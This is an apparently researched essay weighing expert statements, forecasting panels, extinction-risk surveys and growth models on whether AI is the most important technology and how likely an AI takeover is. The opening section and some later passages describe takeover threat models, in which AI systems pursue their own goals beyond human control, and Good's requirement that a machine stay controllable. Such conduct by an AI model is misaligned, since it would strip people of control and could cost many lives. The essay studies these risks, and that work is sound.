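The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). In what he called his most important sentence, Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

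Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals with so much power that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. Even if nobody did, he expected a takeover to end human self-determination, which would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control. He put the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments might step in.

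A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two numbers can't be compared directly, because only the coin flip assumes full speed. He also asked AI developers to temporarily halt work on better training algorithms, since their defences are too weak to keep anyone from stealing the results. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

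### The statements compared

| Statement | AI compared with | "May" or "will" | Good or harm expected | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's radio talk, 1951 | The machines in *Erewhon* | "Should have to expect", on an assumption made for argument's sake | Machines take control; no verdict on whether that is bad | None |
| Importance Principle, 2017 | No other technology | "Could" | Profound change of either kind | Planning and care in proportion |
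| Pichai, 2018 | Electricity and fire | "Probably" | Not specified | None |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Pandemics and nuclear war | Neither; "should" applies to the priority | Harm | Global priority for reducing the risk |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Nothing | "Will", but only in the condition for lifting the prohibition | Harm, by implication | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
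| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | The Industrial Revolution | "May" and "could" | Both | Research, incentives, guardrails and institutions |
| IMF lecture, October 2026 | The internet and phones | "Will" | Great wealth, potentially great peril | Preparation, so that countries share the benefits |
| Hinton Lectures, November 2026 | An adult supervised by a child | "High risk" | Harm | Urgent work to prevent a takeover |

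Only Pichai placed AI above the great inventions of the past. The extinction statement compares AI with other dangers, not with other technologies. The most confident wording came from individuals, such as Clark, who declared that the singularity had begun. They could speak for themselves, while 200 economists had to agree on wording that all of them could accept.

### What a joint statement can show

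A joint statement can rebut the claim that no serious expert holds a view, because it shows who was willing to sign it. In May 2023, two of the field's most honoured researchers signed a sentence about human extinction from AI, so nobody could truthfully say afterwards that only outsiders worried about it. Sixteen Nobel laureates similarly established that the possibility of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution is a respectable subject in economics.

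"We Must Act Now" states the minimum on which its signers agree, and many of them believe much more. For example, Clark, whom CMS (2026) lists as a signer, signed a sentence beginning "AI may" in July and announced the singularity in October. Axios attributed the breadth of the agreement to the organisers' keeping the text "tight and vague". A more precise text would have been better evidence of what the signers thought, but fewer people would have signed it.

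A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks an event is. Suppose half the signers of a text saying that an event "may" happen think it 10% likely, and the other half think it 90% likely. Their average is 50%, which none of them believes. The text would be the same if they had all said 10% or all said 90%. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is one person's view, but it gives a probability, which thousands of signatures on such a text do not.

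The number of names is equally hard to interpret. The organisers of "We Must Act Now" invited people they had chosen, including Acemoglu and McAfee, and did not count those who declined, so two hundred signatures could represent most economists who have studied AI or a small minority of them. The signatories of different statements also overlap. Bengio signed those of 2023, 2025 and 2026, so the three statements do not come from independent groups of experts who reached similar conclusions. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, described the July text as reflecting its individual signers' views and as one contribution to an unsettled debate.

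### Why Acemoglu signed

A signer's reasons can be far from the organisers', as with Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. He had long doubted that AI would have large economic effects and had published an estimate that it would raise productivity only slightly. In an interview published three weeks before the July statement, he called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, called him the field's most rigorous sceptic of such claims, but noted that recent advances had made him more worried about disruption in the near term. Many of Acemoglu's projections had puzzled Brynjolfsson.

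Among the organisers, Korinek argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI; Brynjolfsson warned that AI's abilities were advancing far faster than anyone's understanding of their economic effects. Acemoglu was mainly concerned with the technology's direction. Smith quotes him as saying that he could not have signed the first version and that he helped to revise it. The ending, about steering AI to complement people, mattered most to him. He regards the pursuit of AGI as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Brynjolfsson also wants AI that complements people, but Acemoglu would have reason to want a change of direction even if AI had only a modest effect on growth.

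Acemoglu's later remarks fit this reading. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans reprinted questions that Acemoglu had posted online in October. Acemoglu agreed there that AI is "potentially very important and transformative", and argued that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction. But he doubted that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence, and suspected that they were building "distorted intelligence", a brittle system that malfunctions more as people demand more of it. Gans replied that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted. Acemoglu had also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but a person can support a prohibition without expecting anyone to build superintelligence soon.

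Acemoglu's signature on "We Must Act Now" is good evidence that he wants governments to redirect AI, but not that he expects a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. In its announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), the MIT Stone Center, which he co-directs, quotes only the sentence about steering AI.

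## What surveys and forecasting panels find

Participants in surveys and forecasting panels each give a number, unlike signatories to joint statements, and events can later prove some of those numbers wrong. The most useful source on the importance claim is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025.

The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute asks the same questions of members of the public and of "superforecasters", most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Panelists get new questions every month and explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

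For many questions, panelists give low, middle and high estimates, with a 25% chance that the truth falls below the low one. In 2025 the median expert's middle estimate was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The low estimate was 9%, about double the share in late 2024.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the spread in the forecasts came about equally from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and from disagreement between them. A quarter of the experts thought that AI-discovered drugs would earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%. Experts who work in industry did not systematically expect faster progress than economists or policy specialists did, which is some evidence that high hopes for AI don't come mainly from people who sell it. The heads of the leading AI companies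 did expect faster progress, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the 2030 scenario closest to those predictions, and 28% to one in which progress stalled near the level of 2025.

### The panel's answers for 2040

In the summer of 2025, experts gave a 32% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach at least level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale that rates electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The public gave a 22% chance. When the institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9, 11% of level 10 and 30% of a lower level. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, with 34% for level 8, 23% for level 9 and 8.5% for level 10.

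The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If each level is taken literally as ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' rise corresponds to about 1.6 times the impact and the superforecasters' to about 2.5 times. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Some participants changed their answers by more than one level, 15% upward and 11% downward.

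These answers give the importance claim limited support. AI could reach level 9 without outranking agriculture. Only level 10 clearly puts AI above every earlier invention, and the experts gave AI about a one in nine chance of reaching it by 2040.

The question's 2040 deadline also falls before most of the experts expect AGI. The institute defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all tasks in every desk-based occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The forecasts for 2040 therefore mostly concern AI that falls short of AGI, and someone who gives an 11% chance of level 10 by 2040 could consistently give a much higher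 chance for 2100.

The institute asked separately whether AI's effects would be good or bad. 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. However, 68% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### The Millennium Prize problems as a test

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven math problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%.

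About a year after the forecast, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with some part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, and another model then took 17 hours to put it into Lean. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. The forecast covered substantial help as well as full solutions, so it came true whether or not the agents are credited with the full solution. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

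One way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The median expert scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%. Experts who answered below 30% score above 0.49.

This score overstates the panel's accuracy because it ignores timing. The panel was right that AI would probably do it, but apparently far off about when. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and most forecasters presumably thought the later years were likelier than the first.

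Other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the latest wave of a long-running survey by the research group AI Impacts, which over 1,000 published AI researchers answered in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this calibre was about 2054. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a genuinely new idea.

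The Riemann hypothesis is a second test, and a stricter one, because forecasters had already seen Navier–Stokes solved. Williams reports that the panel's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. One miss on a 10% forecast would prove little, but this is the second miss in the same direction within three months.

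### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, published his review in October 2026, before the Riemann proof. He compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated its speed, since what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

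His clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

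Todd offers two explanations. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misread low test scores. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to a good result than it looks.

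Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of his examples are closely related, since a model that gets better at mathematics tends to get better at programming, so they are closer to a few independent tests than to a dozen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was less critical of forecasts made one year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People seem to predict AI's test scores fairly well a year ahead, but to underestimate them over longer periods.

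Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects much more accurately. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. They somewhat underestimated AI's use at work. The typical forecast was 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

This matters for the 2040 forecasts because the Technological Richter Scale measures effects on society, and a theorem has little effect until somebody uses it. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The panel's record is a reason to suspect that its AGI dates are too late, but a weaker reason to raise the 24% and 11% forecasts, which depend as much on how quickly hospitals, firms and governments change what they do.

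The panelists have been revising their forecasts. Superforecasters, whom Todd found to be the most mistaken, raised their mean level on the scale by nearly twice as much as the experts did, and their median date for AGI is now 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Even so, some of the new forecasts were soon out of date. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete reliably by December. A new model came within 20 minutes of that figure before the survey had closed.

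### Three surveys about catastrophe

Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful, so on the safety claim the surveys mainly show what people believe. The best-known figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues. A second survey, in February 2026, went to people about to attend a summit on existential risk, and 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety let the organisers publish their answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a third survey, in which a team at University College London (UCL) questioned over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries.

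| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers | How likely is AI to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 59 AI safety leaders | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 3,718 AI researchers who answered UCL's question | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |

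Most of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from who answered. People who think AI is safe rarely work in AI safety, and they are even less likely to be invited to a summit on it. Some readers of the results complained that, even within the field, the organisers had favoured people with a particular cluster of views. The questions also differ. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so their answers cover all causes, including nuclear war, and one respondent put most of the probability on the collapse of civilisation. Another gave extinction less than 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not be bad. The safety leaders' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

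In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### How a probability differs from a main worry

Karanam calls the UCL result a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Her team sorted the answers by hand, which she acknowledges involved subjective judgement. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk, but the three categories together total at most 8.4%.

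But the result is consistent with a median of 5%. All 3,718 respondents could have put the risk of extinction at 5% without any of them naming it as their main worry. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end human control of the future this century, and is certain that criminals will use AI to imitate people's voices next year. If she can name only one main worry, she will probably say fraud, because it is closer, more certain and easier to picture.

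Her answer would be odd only if worry had to be proportional to expected harm. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than fraud will ever cause. But few people worry that way about anything, and whether they should is an ethical question. The UCL survey is good evidence that most AI researchers aren't focused on extinction, but it can't show how many think it could happen.

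The safety leaders' answers were similarly split. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was five times the researchers', yet when asked where their field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, they slightly favoured spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. These answers can be consistent, because a person can think one danger is more likely and another is more neglected.

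*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want that because they see a 5% chance of extinction, or only because they expect job losses.

### Criticisms of the AI Impacts survey

The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to how AI Impacts had obtained it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and some required respondents to assume that AI able to outperform humans at everything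 will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had. Others noted that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders, who have also paid for campaigns about AI's existential risks.

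Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people did not know it would mention extinction. About 15% of those invited responded, compared with 4% for UCL's survey, and 95% of those who started finished. Her most persuasive reply is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk.

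AI Impacts asked three other versions of the extinction question that didn't tell respondents to assume such machines would exist, and the medians were no lower. Dietterich's objection to that assumption therefore weakens the headline figure less than it seems to.

In a discussion thread preserved as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano calculated how much uneven response rates could skew the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Even if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share among published AI researchers would still be about 20%.

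The wording of the questions is a bigger problem, and Grace and colleagues documented much of it themselves. Asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. Asked the same about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. Answers also depended on whether respondents were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability or for its probability by a given year. Half were asked each way. On the question about tasks, the 50% mark was 17 years away according to the first group's answers and 34 years away according to the second's.

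The risk figures may be just as fragile. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, and his colleagues showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Surveyed researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. If the figures were a mistake, more thought should have lowered them.

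That reply makes it unlikely that most respondents meant a tiny probability, but the 5% figure is still not a measurement of the risk. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts agrees that its numbers are rough guesses. It defends them on the narrower ground that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey proved them wrong.

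## The argument that AI could speed up invention itself

The main reason for ranking AI above every earlier technology is that AI could invent things itself. Steam engines could pump water out of mines, but people still had to design better engines. An AI system able to do the work of scientists and engineers would speed up progress in every field they work in, including the design of AI.

### Good's "last invention"

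The statistician I. J. Good made this argument several times. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces an early version to 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people building machines with the latent intelligence of first a small lizard, then a baby and then, for a little more money, the baby Newton. They would educate the last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever after that, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

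The best-known version came three years later in Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Gizmodo and many other retellings end the quotation there, but Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Without that condition, it might still be the last invention people make, because it could destroy them.

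Good defines the machine as one that surpasses people at everything, including designing machines, so it is hard to deny that it could design a better one. The weak step is from better machines to an explosion. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points more intelligent on some scale, and each later machine achieves half the gain of the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

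Good had considered a similar possibility in 1962. He wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, people might have to settle for machines that retrieved information, translated languages and wrote mostly uninspired poetry at great speed. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

### Karnofsky's loop

Karnofsky's "most important century" series reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. For most of the past, according to Cold Takes, more resources led to more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. In Karnofsky's example, eight people each have one idea for growing food. If each idea increases the harvest by half, their ideas raise it from 8 units of food to 205, which feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. This feedback loop ended a couple of centuries ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources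 began to make people richer instead of more numerous.

AI could restore the loop because a company can spend its profits on running more AI systems, whereas raising and training more scientists takes decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly argues that standard models of research-driven growth become explosive once investment can increase the supply of labour. Karnofsky's name for such AI is PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he described it as a digital scientist, engineer or entrepreneur that people could copy and run at high speed. Advances that might otherwise take 100,000 years could then take ten years, or even one.

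Critics of the series object that it never defines how to measure a century's importance, so nobody can check whether this one is the most important. Karnofsky put the chance at 15–30% that this is the most important century "in one sense or another", which is hard to evaluate without knowing the senses. Another objection is that if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will span more than ten million centuries, so the starting odds that any particular one matters most are below one in ten million.

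Karnofsky has described this second objection as close to his biggest source of past hesitation. He replies that this century is far from average, since the economy can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about 8,200 years before the galaxy has too few atoms to support it. This reply helps his case, because if the most important century has to be one of rapid growth, there are fewer than a hundred candidates and the starting odds rise to about 1%. Getting from 1% to 15% still requires specific evidence that AI able to automate science is coming, beyond the fact that this century is unusual.

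This objection doesn't apply to the claim that AI is humanity's most important technology, because that claim is about technologies rather than centuries. If PASTA arrives in 2150, this century may not be the most important one, but AI would be just as important.

### The growth model

A feedback loop can fizzle out, run at a steady pace or explode. Economists tell these cases apart with a model based on work by Charles Jones in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort. Technology then improves at the rate

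d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^φ × *R*^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped biology, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work.

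Suppose that AI does the research and that *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because better technology lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *k* × *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *k*^λ × *A*^(φ + λ)

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ is below 1, growth slows as technology improves. If the sum is 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *A* reaches infinity in finite time.

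The table shows three cases with λ = 0.75, the value Forethought uses. In each case, *A* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| Years | φ = −0.25 (sum 0.5) | φ = 0.25 (sum 1) | φ = 0.75 (sum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 18 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Below the line, *A* equals (1 + 0.05*t*)² and the growth rate halves to 5% by year 20. Above the line, *A* equals 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)², and most of the growth comes in the last two years before year 20. The two cases are almost identical after two years, so a short run of data can't show which one applies.

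Nobody seriously expects an infinite value, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the prediction of one as a sign that the model must stop fitting before the predicted date. He also shows that the standard equation reaches infinity too easily because it treats improvement as continuous, whereas people or AI systems build one system and then use it to build the next, and each round takes time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a month, at most 48 rounds fit into four years, and the result is finite however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential while remaining finite,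 and Ord considers this the normal form of an explosion.

What *A* measures also matters. Many models of AI research use computing efficiency, which determines how many AI workers a given set of chips can run. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a criticism similar to Ord's.

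A reader of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, objected that AI copies are identical, while each human recruit brings different training and ideas. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring real engineers has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company made up only of Avas would share all her blind spots. If the reader is right, research effort grows more slowly than the number of copies, and explosive growth is harder to reach.

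### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives several examples of research becoming less productive. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

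The growth model accounts for this through φ. Suppose each doubling of technology takes 50% more research than the last. With a fixed workforce, each doubling also takes 50% longer. But if every doubling of technology also doubles the AI workforce, and the workers don't get in each other's way, the next doubling takes only three-quarters as long (1.5 ÷ 2). If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 50% longer even with the larger workforce, and progress slows. The objection therefore depends on whether the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce. Chipmakers overcame an eighteenfold decline in research productivity by spending far more on research, and AI might supply a similar increase in research effort in other fields.

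Forethought's estimate for the whole economy is pessimistic. In the notation used here, its φ is −1.4, so φ + λ is −0.65, far below the line. Forethought nevertheless calculates that AI could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. It assumes that the number of effective AI researchers grows fivefold every year, whether or not new ideas cause that growth. Invention could therefore speed up enormously without an explosive loop, but only as long as something else, such as building more data centres, keeps adding researchers.

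### Work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with nine years of analysis and design and one year of trials. AI that finishes the first nine years' work in an instant turns this into a one-year project. The project is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's analysis will make it any faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the speed of the whole increases by a factor of

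1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 5.3 times as fast. If that 90% takes no time, the job gets done ten times as fast. A hundredfold gain requires eliminating 99% of the original time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad, who credits the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, uses the same reasoning against claims of rapid AI self-improvement.

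Several parts of AI research may be hard to automate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list human judgement, data and the chips needed to train models and run experiments. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its products 10%. Better ideas don't make a month-long experiment finish sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also discusses how limited computing power and data could slow the loop.

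There are good replies to this objection. The share of work that resists automation isn't fixed. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 10%, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to twenty. Laboratories can also reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. If chips are scarce and thinking is plentiful, an AI system can spend much longer choosing each experiment and run fewer of them. Higher revenue can also pay for more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower.

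Such changes may bring only temporary bursts of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Once AI has made such gains, progress depends on the parts it hasn't improved.

The objection that some work would remain unautomated is much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against the claim that AI is humanity's most important technology. A tenfold speed-up sustained for a decade would bring a century of progress, even though slow adoption by organisations would delay its effects.

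### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis narrowly, as the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. But he argues that such growth is so unusual that the claim needs exceptionally good evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, suggested that once engineers had copied a human brain in software, they could quickly improve the copy. Thorstad replies that new technologies normally improve quickly at first, and that this doesn't show the improvement will last.

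He gives two reasons for doubt besides harder ideas and bottlenecks. One is that physical limits eventually slow any process. The best circuits already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly creates heat problems. The other is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

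The chess example is weaker than it looks. Elo points measure players' strength, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady gain in points is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Whether intelligence has grown quickly or slowly also depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument and for anyone who predicts that AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

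His warning about extrapolation is more persuasive. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. On Karnofsky's account, the forecast failed because extra resources stopped producing extra people. The AI loop could break similarly if extra AI researchers stopped producing better AI, perhaps because they had run out of chips or data for their experiments.

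*Rebooting the singularity* replies that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The weaker version also makes nearly as strong a case for AI's importance. If AI brought fifty years of scientific progress in five years and progress then returned to its old pace, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, but there would still be a good case that AI is more important than electricity. AI can also advance other sciences without improving itself, as the discoveries in Clark's IMF lecture show.

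### How well AI does AI research

By late 2026, AI systems had become very good at research tasks with a clear measure of success, but were much less reliable at deciding what to study and when to abandon an approach.

METR bases its time horizons mostly on software tasks. Episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), with METR researcher David Rein, gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

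In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured the work its staff gave to AI agents. It estimated that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI had published an earlier account of how AI was speeding up its research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, at the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

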